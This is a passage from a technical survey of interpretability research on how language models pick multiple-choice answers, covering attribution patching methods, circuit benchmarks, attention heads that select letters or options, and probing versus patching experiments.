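The two formulas agree when the output moves in equal steps. To see how they can differ, take two components, P and Q, whose effects on $d$ add up. P's effect equals its output. Q's effect is four times its output until the output reaches 0.2, and stays at 0.8 from then on. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 over four steps.

| | P | Q |
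|---|---|---|
| Output at each point | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 1 |
| Gradient at the start of each step | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 0 |
| True effect of patching | 1 | 0.8 |
| EAP-IG score | 1 | 3 |
| CEAP score | 1 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG ranks Q far above P because it counts Q's steep gradient three times, including at two steps where Q's output didn't change. CEAP ranks them correctly. It approximates conductance, and Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, as it is here, conductance always gives the larger absolute score to the branch whose patch changes the output more. They call this property additive order preservation and showed that integrated gradients lack it.

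Also, if a set of connections is just enough to carry everything the output depends on, their conductance scores sum to the whole difference in output between the two prompts. Patching effects don't necessarily sum to that difference.

The proof about ordering covers sums of separate branches, but in a transformer early heads feed later ones, so experiments are needed too. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, found a circuit for each, and compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks, none of them multiple choice, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and in some cases more. Both methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. The gain is therefore in stability under resampling. CEAP doesn't remove a larger source of variation, since different templates of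 one task can still give very different circuits.

### Token positions and attention

A connection's score usually combines all token positions. The Mamba study, for example, summed each connection's scores over the positions in a prompt and then averaged over prompts. If a head passes on information that raises $d$ by 2 at the third option and lowers it by 2 at the first, the sum is zero and the head looks irrelevant.

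Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP; Haklay and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between token positions. It can score a connection from an early component at the token "C" to a later head at the last token, so it shows where in the prompt the information came from. The score is still the change in the sender's output times the receiver's gradient, and one backward pass still yields all the gradients. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses PEAP on models that grade texts.

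Feldhus and colleagues needed the two prompts in each pair to have the same number of tokens. This is awkward with multiple-choice questions, because swapping a long option with a short one shifts every token in between. They also corrected the signs before combining the pairs. The higher rating belonged to one prompt in half of the pairs and to the other prompt in the rest, so a plain sum of gradients could have cancelled out a real effect.

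AtP*, published in 2024 by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, corrects two errors in attribution patching for single components. One occurs in heads whose attention has saturated. AtP* corrects it by recomputing the attention weights exactly from the patched queries or keys and using the gradient only for later steps. This takes little compute because attention weights are a small part of the whole computation.

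The other error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises $d$ by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 through a later head, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −3 instead of −2, the estimated total is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the later head's layer leaves an estimate of 3, so the average is no longer zero. This requires as many backward passes as the model has layers, 80 for Chinchilla, still far fewer than 5,200 runs.

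### Learning a gate for each head

All these methods rank components or connections by the effect of changing one at a time. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted all the heads together in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $G_i$ between 0 and 1, froze the rest of the model, and used gradient descent to find the gates that make the correct text most probable. This method resembles the continuous search by Yan and colleagues, but it needs no source prompt because a closed gate sets the head's output to zero.

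A gate near 1 could mean that the model needs the head, or only that nothing pushed the gate down. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues added a small pressure on the gates:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{correct text} \mid \text{prompt}, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sigma^{-1}(G_i)$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse sigmoid function with its extreme values cut off, and it increases with the gate. They first fitted the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then fitted them twice more from that starting point. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and gives $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed and gives $G^-$.

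| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

A head is facilitating if its gate stays open even under pressure to close, interfering if its gate stays closed even under pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure either way. When the researchers switched heads off in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probability of the correct text fell for facilitating heads, rose for interfering heads and stayed about the same for irrelevant ones, as expected.

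However, a head's label depends heavily on the values of the other gates. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates from ten random seeds on three kinds of task. Over all tasks, 84% of heads were labeled facilitating or interfering for at least one seed. On commonsense questions, only 3 to 5% of heads were facilitating for every seed in three of the models, and 19% in the largest. Apparently, many different sets of heads are enough for the task, and each run finds one. A gate is therefore better evidence that a head belongs to one of these sets than that the model relies on the head in normal use.

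### From a ranked list to a circuit

Scores rank the connections, but researchers still have to decide how many to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the $n$ connections whose scores have the largest absolute values. This can leave some connections with nothing feeding into them or no path to the output, so Wu and colleagues removed those afterwards. Researchers can also set a target performance first, as in the Mamba study, and use a binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked connections that reaches it.

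Sorting by absolute value keeps connections that work against the answer as well as those that support it. Both belong in a circuit meant to explain what the model does, but if the aim is to find what makes the model answer correctly, it makes sense to keep only the connections with positive scores.

Researchers then test the circuit as a whole. They run the base prompt, set every connection outside the circuit to its value on the source prompt, and let only the circuit respond to the base prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

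$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{d_{\text{circuit}} - d_{\text{empty}}}{d_{\text{full}} - d_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference in the normal model, and $d_{\text{empty}}$ is the logit difference when every connection carries the source prompt's values. If these are +4 and −4, a circuit with a logit difference of +2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that lower the logit difference.

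Like the patching score, this ratio is unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same logit difference. For one prompt about verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 connections whose faithfulness was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, but with more connections the gap rose to around 80. The circuit hadn't become that much worse, and they traced most such extreme values to the small denominator.

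A circuit's test result also depends on whether the test keeps only the chosen connections or every connection leaving a chosen component. The second option lets information pass through connections that the search didn't select. On a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

### How the methods score on multiple-choice questions

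Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) to compare methods on equal terms. Two of its four circuit-finding tasks are multiple choice. One is a synthetic set modelled on Colors, so the prompt already contains the answer and the model only has to find its letter. It has 110 questions for finding circuits, 50 for tuning, and two test sets of 50. The other uses real science questions from ARC in the same four-option layout, with ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge scored separately. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if it answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. This leaves Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion) for the colour questions, and only Llama for ARC-Challenge.

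Each question comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which acts as the source prompt. The score compares the right answer to the original question with the right answer to the counterfactual. (A separate part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate the position and the letter of the right option as distinct variables.)

The benchmark measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. A circuit that exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list these distances:

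| CMD (lower is better) | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Gemma | Colours, Llama | ARC-Easy, Gemma | ARC-Easy, Llama | ARC-Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

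All three methods do far better than chance, but averaging gradients doesn't consistently improve the results, and plain EAP has the lowest distance on ARC-Challenge. With 50 colour questions in a test set, differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The gap between tasks is clearer, with both versions of EAP-IG scoring 0.01 or better for Llama on two-digit arithmetic and on completing a sentence with the right name. The model may rely on more connections to answer science questions, or the estimates may be worse there, and we can't tell which from these scores.

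On the CPR, the version of EAP-IG that blends embeddings beats EAP in all six columns:

| CPR (higher is better) | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Gemma | Colours, Llama | ARC-Easy, Gemma | ARC-Easy, Llama | ARC-Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.05 | 1.53 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Components only, with averaged gradients | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

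The method in the last row scores whole components instead of connections. It has the best result in the table on Llama's colour questions and the worst on Llama's ARC questions. A random circuit with a CMD of 0.74 would have a CPR of about 0.26 if its curve stayed below 1, so on ARC these circuits seem to be no better than random ones. Keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, which quickly uses up the allowed circuit size.

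Exact patching isn't always better than the estimates. On Qwen's colour questions, Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 0.85 for actually patching each connection, the same as for EAP and below the 1.16 for EAP-IG. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, exact patching scores higher, at 2.30 against 1.20 for EAP and 1.85 for EAP-IG. Even a perfect measurement of each connection's separate effect doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because the connections have to work together.

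The type of ablation matters more than the averaging. When researchers computed EAP scores with average activations instead of activations from the counterfactual prompt, the CMD on Qwen's colour questions rose from 0.07 to 0.21. But all the tests used counterfactual values, so this comparison favours scores computed with those values.

Arad and colleagues ran the 2025 shared task, an open competition on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several methods. Their best version averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG, and a slower method that learns which connections to remove. For Qwen on the colour questions, it reached a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 1.19, slightly better than any one method alone. They submitted no multiple-choice results for the larger models.

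Nikankin and colleagues still scored connections with EAP-IG but changed how they selected the circuit from those scores. They recomputed the scores on resampled training questions and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the connections that had the highest positive scores, filled the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores, and used an optimiser to choose the final set. On Llama's colour questions, this raised the CPR to 1.22, from 1.05 for EAP-IG. But the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP, probably because some of the circuits favoured the right letter much more strongly than the full model does.

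## Which components put the letter into the output?

A circuit's faithfulness measures how well a set of components reproduces the model's answers, but not what each component does. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues spent many months working out the components' roles by hand for part of Chinchilla. Later studies of other models support much of their account, but also point to heads that read a different part of the prompt.

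### Forty-five components in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues used the six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, because they assumed the circuit would be easier to find there. Their prompts contained no worked examples and ended with "Answer: (". The open bracket encourages the model to continue with a bare letter. Without it, the model might split its probability between several versions of the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space.

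They ranked the components by their net direct effect on the right letter, averaged over 128 prompts. A few components had fairly large effects and many had small ones. The top 45 (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the summed positive effect. These 45 are less than 1% of Chinchilla's 5,200 components. The sum leaves out components with negative effects, so the 45 don't account for 80% of the final logit difference.

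The researchers then patched all 45 together, using another question with a different right answer as the source prompt. This recovered most of Chinchilla's normal accuracy on the source prompt, and most of the probability it normally gives to the right letter. The 45 components are therefore nearly enough to carry the choice to the output. They may not make the choice, though, because direct effects favour components near the end of the computation, which could be passing on a decision from earlier ones.

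### Where the heads attend

To find out what the 32 heads do, the researchers looked at where each one attends from the last token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, since a head that attends to a very short value vector copies almost nothing. Most of the heads fell into four groups:

| Group | Where the heads attend | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
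| Correct-letter heads | The label of the right option | Copy that letter to the output |
| Uniform heads | All four labels, about equally | Unclear |
| Single-letter heads | Mostly one fixed label | Support one particular letter |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt | Strengthen information already there |

The groups blend into one another, and a few heads fit none of them. The role given to the amplification heads is a guess based on their attention patterns and their position late in the network.

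It is puzzling that single-letter heads reach the top 45, because most of them seem to behave the same way whichever option is right. Suppose a head always adds 3 to the logit of B and nothing to the other letters. Its net effect on the right letter is +2.25 when B is right and −0.75 when any other letter is, which averages to zero if each letter is right equally often, so the head shouldn't rank that high. Either these heads add somewhat more when their own letter is right, or the 128 prompts contained an uneven mix of answers. The first explanation has some support, since the team mentions in its informal summary a head that attends to B if B is correct.

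Most of the 13 MLP layers are specialised too. Each adds a lot when one or two particular letters are right, and otherwise adds little or even favours wrong letters. Several such layers could together cover all four letters, so a model that answers well in general may rely partly on components that work only for some answers.

### A head that works through other heads

A correct-letter head attends to the correct label, but the vector at that label can't encode the option's text because the text comes later in the prompt. The query at the last token therefore probably already contains information about which label to look for.

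A head could get around this because the vector at a label can contain information about the options before it. The head could exclude every label after the right option, then select the remaining label with the most wrong options before it. If C is right, the labels A, B and C remain, and C has the most wrong options before it. The researchers thought that one head, L30 H45 (head 45 in layer 30), might do something like this.

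They used path patching to look for the source of the queries in the other correct-letter heads. This method changes what one component passes to another without changing the first component's other effects. They took each earlier component's output from a second prompt, fed it only into those heads' queries, and measured how much attention shifted to the second prompt's correct label.

L24 H18 had the strongest and most consistent effect. It attends from the last token to the final tokens of the right option's text and copies information from there. In the power-failure question, such a head would attend to the end of "flashlights and batteries", and its output would make the correct-letter heads attend to A. Lieberum and colleagues call such heads content gatherers, and found two others with strong effects, L19 H51 and L26 H20. These heads sometimes divide their attention between the ends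 of two options, which suggests uncertainty about the right answer.

L24 H18 therefore has a large total effect mainly because it changes where later heads attend. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a similar arrangement in a task about coloured objects. In that task, attention heads called content gatherers attend to the object in the question, and their output directs later heads to the colour that the model should copy.

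### How a correct-letter head finds its label

The researchers collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four labels from 1,024 prompts. They split each query $q$ and key $k$ into an average over the dataset, $\bar q$ or $\bar k$, and a deviation from it, $q_\delta$ or $k_\delta$. The match between a query and a key then has four parts:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q_\delta \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$$

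The first two parts are the same for all four labels, so they can't favour any of them. The third part would matter if the key at the right label carried some general mark of correctness, but the measurements showed no sign of this. Only the fourth part identified the right label, so the head finds it by matching something specific in the query to something specific in the key.

To see how the keys and queries matched, the researchers applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variance. Attention computed from only these three worked as well as the full version when patched into another prompt.

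L40 H62, a correct-letter head, has the largest direct effect of any head. In the three dimensions, its keys form four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Its queries point towards the correct letter's cluster but are more spread out, perhaps because the model is more certain about some questions than others.

Any four points fit into three dimensions, and four points at similar distances from one another form a tetrahedron, so the shape itself isn't surprising. The more informative findings are that the queries line up with the right keys and that the head does no worse without the remaining 20 to 35% of the variance. In every correct-letter head, though, the average vectors of at least two letters overlap considerably, so the letters aren't perfectly separated.

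The researchers summarised such a head as a short program, which comes to this:

```
key at each label        = that label's place in the list
query at the last token  = place of the right option
attend to the label whose key best matches the query
value at that label      = its letter
raise the logit of that letter
```

Early and middle MLP layers build up the letter's identity at each label, whether or not the option is right. The program is only a first approximation, because "place in the list" explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced A to D with other labels.

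### What the Chinchilla study could not explain

The total effects of individual components were hard to interpret. They varied a lot between prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median effect of zero but a clear effect on some questions. On prompts where B was right, patching in almost any one of the 45 components made the right answer less likely. The researchers didn't know why, but suspected backup behaviour.

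They considered removing components with small total effects from the list, but decided against it because of these results. Later components may therefore cancel what some of the 45 contribute to the right letter. The evidence that the 45 together carry the answer is much stronger than the evidence about any one of them.

The team also didn't work out how the content gatherers find the right option. While exploring, they noticed several components that make the model answer with a letter at all, but they didn't study them. On a synthetic test that required no knowledge, they found largely the same components as on MMLU, which suggests that these components handle the letter and not the subject matter.

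### Layers and heads in Olmo, Llama and Qwen

In 2024 Wiegreffe and colleagues tested Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU, with the answers labelled A to D. Lieberum and colleagues had chosen their components by direct effect, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching to find where the choice enters the last position, and vocabulary projection to see where it becomes a score for a letter.

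In Olmo, patching first changes the letter at layer 24. Attention caused this effect, and patching individual heads on part of HellaSwag traced it to a single head. The letter's projected score rises most a few layers later, so this head seems to act largely through later layers, as L24 H18 does in Chinchilla. (The matching layer number is a coincidence, since Chinchilla has 80 layers and Olmo has 32.) But patching doesn't show where a head attends, so we can't conclude that the Olmo head is a content gatherer.

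Projection gave different results for the layers after 24. At layer 29, the attention and MLP outputs both raised the letters' scores sharply. The MLP layers raised all four scores by about the same amount. The attention outputs of layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the right letter from the others, even though attention has only half as many parameters per layer as the MLP. In any one layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the score of any letter. Most of these heads also raised the right letter's score relative to the others, and some did so only for particular letters. Qwen's heads showed similar patterns.

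In each model, the important layers were largely the same for all three datasets, although accuracy differed a lot between datasets. The important layers differed between models, even between Olmo and Llama, which are similar in size and both have 32 layers. With three worked examples, Olmo's last layers raised the chosen letter's probability to nearly 1. Without examples this didn't happen, although accuracy was similar.

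In both studies, a small number of heads separate the letters, some of these heads serve only particular letters, and the model uses much the same components for simple copying questions as for real ones. The results differ for MLP layers, which help to choose the letter in Chinchilla but hardly do so in Olmo. This may be a real difference between the models, or it could come from averaging, because an MLP layer that helps one letter and harms another can look neutral.

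### Newer models and heads that read the end of an option

A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, closely repeats the Chinchilla analysis on three Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It used almost the same prompts as the 2023 work and again selected the heads that supplied 80% of the direct effect. These included heads that attend to the right label, heads that attend mainly to one letter, and late heads that attend to the last few tokens.

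But some of the Llama heads attended to the line break after the right option instead of its label. In Chinchilla, nearly all the heads with large direct effects attended to labels or to the end of the prompt, and Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't read the letter from the option's text. It could in principle, because the line break comes after both the label and the text, so the vector there can contain both. In Llama 3, heads that read this position apparently contribute directly to the output letter. The author measured only direct effects and didn't patch anything, so we don't know how much the answer depends on these heads.

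Attention heads that read the end of an option are common. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found them in the middle layers of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each option by how well the key at the line break after it matched the query at the last token, without the model's adjustment for position, and took the highest-scoring option as the head's answer. On HellaSwag without worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right letter 39% of the time, while its best head picked the right option 64% of the time. On MMLU, the two figures were much closer, at 59% and 62.5%.

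A head can score well even if the model doesn't use it, so Tulchinskii and colleagues also ablated every head that scored above chance by setting its output to zero. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B then fell almost to chance. This shows the model needs something in this group of heads, though removing so many at once could also disrupt other computations.

Other heads attend to labels in newer models. Rosenthal and colleagues identified four such heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. But they chose these heads by their attention weights, which don't show whether a head affects the answer.

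An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, gives some idea of what heads respond to at the end of an option. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the residual stream into features, directions that researchers can often label with a meaning. This let them write the match between a query and a key as a sum over pairs of features. They asked the model what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. A fairly small set of heads carried B to the output, and these heads responded to "correct answer" features at that option's tokens. When the researchers weakened these features at option B and added them at A or C, the model's answer changed.

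This looks like the general mark of correctness that was missing from the label keys in Chinchilla. The two results are compatible, because the label comes before the option's text, and a model can judge the option only at the end of that text. However, Kamath and colleagues report their result for only one question.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of single heads in recent models. They were studying how misleading text changes answers, and found one or two heads in each of four models with an unusually strong effect, which they call decision heads. To see whether these heads also matter without misleading text, they used pairs of prompts from BBQ, a benchmark of three-option questions about social stereotypes. The base prompt doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so the right option is that it cannot be determined.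 The source prompt adds the missing information, which makes one of the other two options right. They patched every head in each model, one at a time, on 500 pairs that the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Head | Rank among all heads | Answers changed to the source prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17 H24 | 1 | 44.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29 H11 | 1 | 47.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18 H18 | 1 | 61.0% |
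| OLMo-2 7B | L18 H19 | 2 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H29 | 1 | 6.0% |

All of these except L18 H18 were already on the list of decision heads. Patching Qwen's head moved the logit difference between the two answers by 11.3 on average, compared with 4.6 for Llama's head. It still seldom reversed the choice, because Qwen's original answer led by 22.8 before patching.

Decision heads attend mainly to the line breaks after the options, where Wong and colleagues also found large patching effects. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors at the options already encode which option is which, and that the head copies this information to the last position. Its outputs form four clusters arranged as a tetrahedron, as the keys do in Chinchilla. In OLMo's L18 H18, copying only how the head divided its attention among the options produced 59% of the effect of copying its whole output, so much of its influence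 comes from which option it attends to.

Sun and colleagues therefore compare the heads they found to Chinchilla's content gatherers rather than to its correct-letter heads. Their use of patching could explain why they found this type. Unlike a ranking by direct effect, patching also picks up heads that only pass information to later heads, and those later heads may still have to turn the option's identity into a letter.

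## Does the model choose the option first and find its letter afterwards?

In January 2026, Wong and colleagues proposed that a model answering a multiple-choice question selects an option once it has read the list, and links that option to its label only when it is about to answer. These two stages would fit the decision heads described above. On the power-failure question, the model would first select the flashlights and link them to "A" later.

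The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and a version of Colors that hides the object's name ("This object is white. What color is this object?"). Without the name, the model has to get the color from the prompt instead of from memory. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (".

### What a probe can show

Much of their evidence comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes/no property, the probe computes:

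$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot r + b)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream vector at one layer and token position, $w$ is a direction the probe learns, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

If the probe predicts the property well on new prompts, the vector contains information about it, but the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which later layers never read. Suppose two numbers in the vector are both 1 at the right option and 0 at the wrong ones, and later layers read only the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second number is right every time, but changing that number never changes the answer.

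Mismatches between what a probe can read and what a model uses occur in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the count, although probes could barely read it there. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same positions, but the vectors there no longer influenced the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into features and removed some of them. The output changed much more often when the removed features mattered to both the probe and the model than when they mattered only to the probe. We therefore need interventions to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads.

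### What the probes read at each point in the prompt

Wong and colleagues first trained a yes/no probe at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe's accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end. Although they trained it only on ARC-Easy, it also separated right from wrong options perfectly on the colour questions, from layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen. It had therefore learned something more general than the vocabulary of science questions.

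A second probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. At the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer", the probe could predict the choice from the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy stayed low until the late layers and then rose sharply.

In the training prompts, A always labeled the first option, B the second and so on, so training could not teach the probe to distinguish "the first option" from "A". The researchers therefore shuffled the labels while leaving the option texts in order. If the list begins "C. flashlights" and "A. hats", the winning option, flashlights, is still first, but its letter is now C. They then applied the probe to these prompts without retraining it.

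| Where the probe reads | Place of the winner | Letter of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accurate in middle layers | Inaccurate in all layers |
| Answer tokens, late layers | Inaccurate | Nearly perfect |

This is what we would expect if the model selects an option first and finds its letter later, but it doesn't prove that the letter is missing at the earlier point. During training, each option's place and letter always matched, so the probe could have relied on whichever was easier to read. The letter might still be present at the line break, in a direction the probe didn't learn. A probe trained on shuffled labels would test this better.

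### Patching only what the probe reads

To find out whether these signals affect the answer, Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the vector that the probe reads. If $w$ has length 1, the patch is:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{base}} + \left(w \cdot r_{\text{source}} - w \cdot r_{\text{base}}\right) w$$

Suppose the value along $w$ is 3 on the source prompt and −1 on the base prompt. The patch adds $4w$ to the base vector, which brings the value to 3 and leaves every other direction unchanged.

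They paired each question with a copy in which the right option and one other option had swapped either labels or texts. They patched the line breaks after these two options using the yes/no probe, matching them between prompts either by label or by text. Their score, faithfulness, is 1 when the patch brings the logit of the source prompt's answer to its value on the source prompt. For comparison, they also copied the whole vector.

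| What the options exchanged | Matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Label | 0.870 | 0.937 | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| Labels | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.047 | 0.760 |
| Texts | Label | 0.747 | 0.178 | 0.380 | 0.910 |
| Texts | Text | −0.281 | 0.702 | −0.003 | 0.713 |

Along the probe's direction, matching by label works far better than matching by text. Wong and colleagues conclude that the line breaks contain a small component tied to the label, alongside much more information about the text. But the result has a simpler explanation. Suppose the source prompt has "A. flashlights" and "C. raincoats", and the base prompt has "C. flashlights" and "A. raincoats". "Flashlights" is the correct answer in both, so the correctness signal after it should be high in both. Matching by text then replaces one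 high value with another, which has no effect.

Matching by label copies the high value from "A. flashlights" to "A. raincoats", and the low value from "C. raincoats" to "C. flashlights". The raincoats are now marked as the right option, and the model moves towards A, the answer on the source prompt. A signal that marks an option as right, regardless of its label, would therefore produce the same contrast. The same reasoning applies when the options exchange texts, but it predicts a score of about zero for matching by text, not the −0.281 found in Llama.

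The scores are still good evidence that the models use the correctness signal. In Llama, changing one direction at two line breaks moved the logit 75 to 87% of the way to its value on the source prompt. The same change in Qwen moved it 38 to 45% of the way, so other directions probably matter more there. These results extend the one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Kamath and colleagues changed "correct answer" features on one question.

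One whole-vector score is harder to explain. Llama scores only 0.178 when the texts have changed places and the options are matched by label, even though the copied vector goes to the same place in the list, under the same label, and carries the mark of the right option. Wong and colleagues suggest that the copied vector clashes with the different option text around it, but this doesn't seem to be a problem in Qwen, which scores 0.910.

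### An early signal with little effect

By contrast, patching the directions that the four-way probe reads had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply only at the end of the prompt and was largest at the final token, the open bracket. So the probe can read the winning option early, but changing what it reads there hardly changes the answer.

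The design explains half of this result. When two options exchange labels but keep their positions, the winning option's position is the same in both prompts, so transferring a signal for that position from one prompt to the other would change nothing. Only the pairs with exchanged texts can test for such a signal. The early effect was negligible for those pairs too, so we need another explanation.

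The last position may collect information from the line break after each option rather than from a summary at the end of the list. In that case, the winner signal after the last option would be a by-product, and patching it would leave intact the marks after the other options, which would still favour the original answer. This would fit the strong effects of the yes/no signal and the heads that attend to several line breaks at once.

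The probe might also have learned a direction that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary regression probes can accurately read a variable along directions where interventions have little of the expected effect. Adding a penalty for large weights mostly solved the problem when the researchers chose the penalty's strength by testing interventions. In the earlier example with two numbers, the penalty makes the probe divide its weight equally between them, so patching along its direction also changes the number that later layers read. Wong and colleagues used such a penalty, but they chose its strength by how well the probe predicted. They also point out that their two probes aren't directly comparable, because the yes/no patch changes one dimension and the four-way patch changes several.

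The large effect at the final token is less informative than its size suggests. Late in the network, the model is about to convert that token's vector into scores for letters. A direction that predicts the letter there is probably close to the direction that raises the letter's score, so patching it comes close to setting the answer directly.

Interventions therefore provide evidence that the models mark individual options as correct while reading them, but only probes provide evidence that the models settle on one option before reaching the answer tokens.

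### Finding the letter from the place

*MIB*, the benchmark whose circuit-finding results were discussed earlier, provides better evidence for the second stage. Another part of the benchmark tests the hypothesis that the model works out the position of the right option, then looks up the label there. The source prompts change the position of the right option, the letters used as labels, or both.

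Changing both the order of the options and their labels lets researchers distinguish the two steps. Suppose the right option is first on the base prompt, where the labels are A to D, and third on the source prompt, where its label is R. The model should answer C, the third label on the base prompt, if researchers copy only the option's place, and R if they copy only its letter.

To find the parts of the vector that hold each variable, the benchmark uses distributed alignment search (DAS). This method uses gradient descent to find a set of directions in the residual stream that, when patched, produce the predicted answers. Unlike a probe, it learns from the results of interventions. The table gives the percentage of patched runs with the predicted answer, at the best layer for each model:

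| | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Gemma-2 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 | ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place, DAS | 100 | 93 | 91 | 88 | 84 |
| Place, whole vector | 99 | 77 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| Letter, DAS | 95 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 99 |

High scores for the letter are unsurprising, because near the end of the network the vector at the last token must contain the model's answer. The scores for place are more convincing, because in the example above C isn't the right answer to either prompt, so the patch can't have produced it by copying a finished answer. The model must have combined the place from one prompt with the labels of the other.

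In Gemma-2, the place signal appears in the middle layers, first at the label of the correct option and then at the last token. The label comes before the option's text, so the vector there probably encodes the label's place in the list rather than whether the option is correct. That would match the keys that correct-letter heads use in Chinchilla.

DAS searches for directions that give the predicted answers under intervention, so it might find some that play little part in normal runs. The benchmark tests only questions that the model answers correctly, so we can't use it to tell whether wrong answers come from selecting the wrong option or from finding the wrong letter. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear methods did substantially better than the benchmark's baselines in the 2025 competition, so linear directions may not fully capture these variables.

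### How models link items in other tasks

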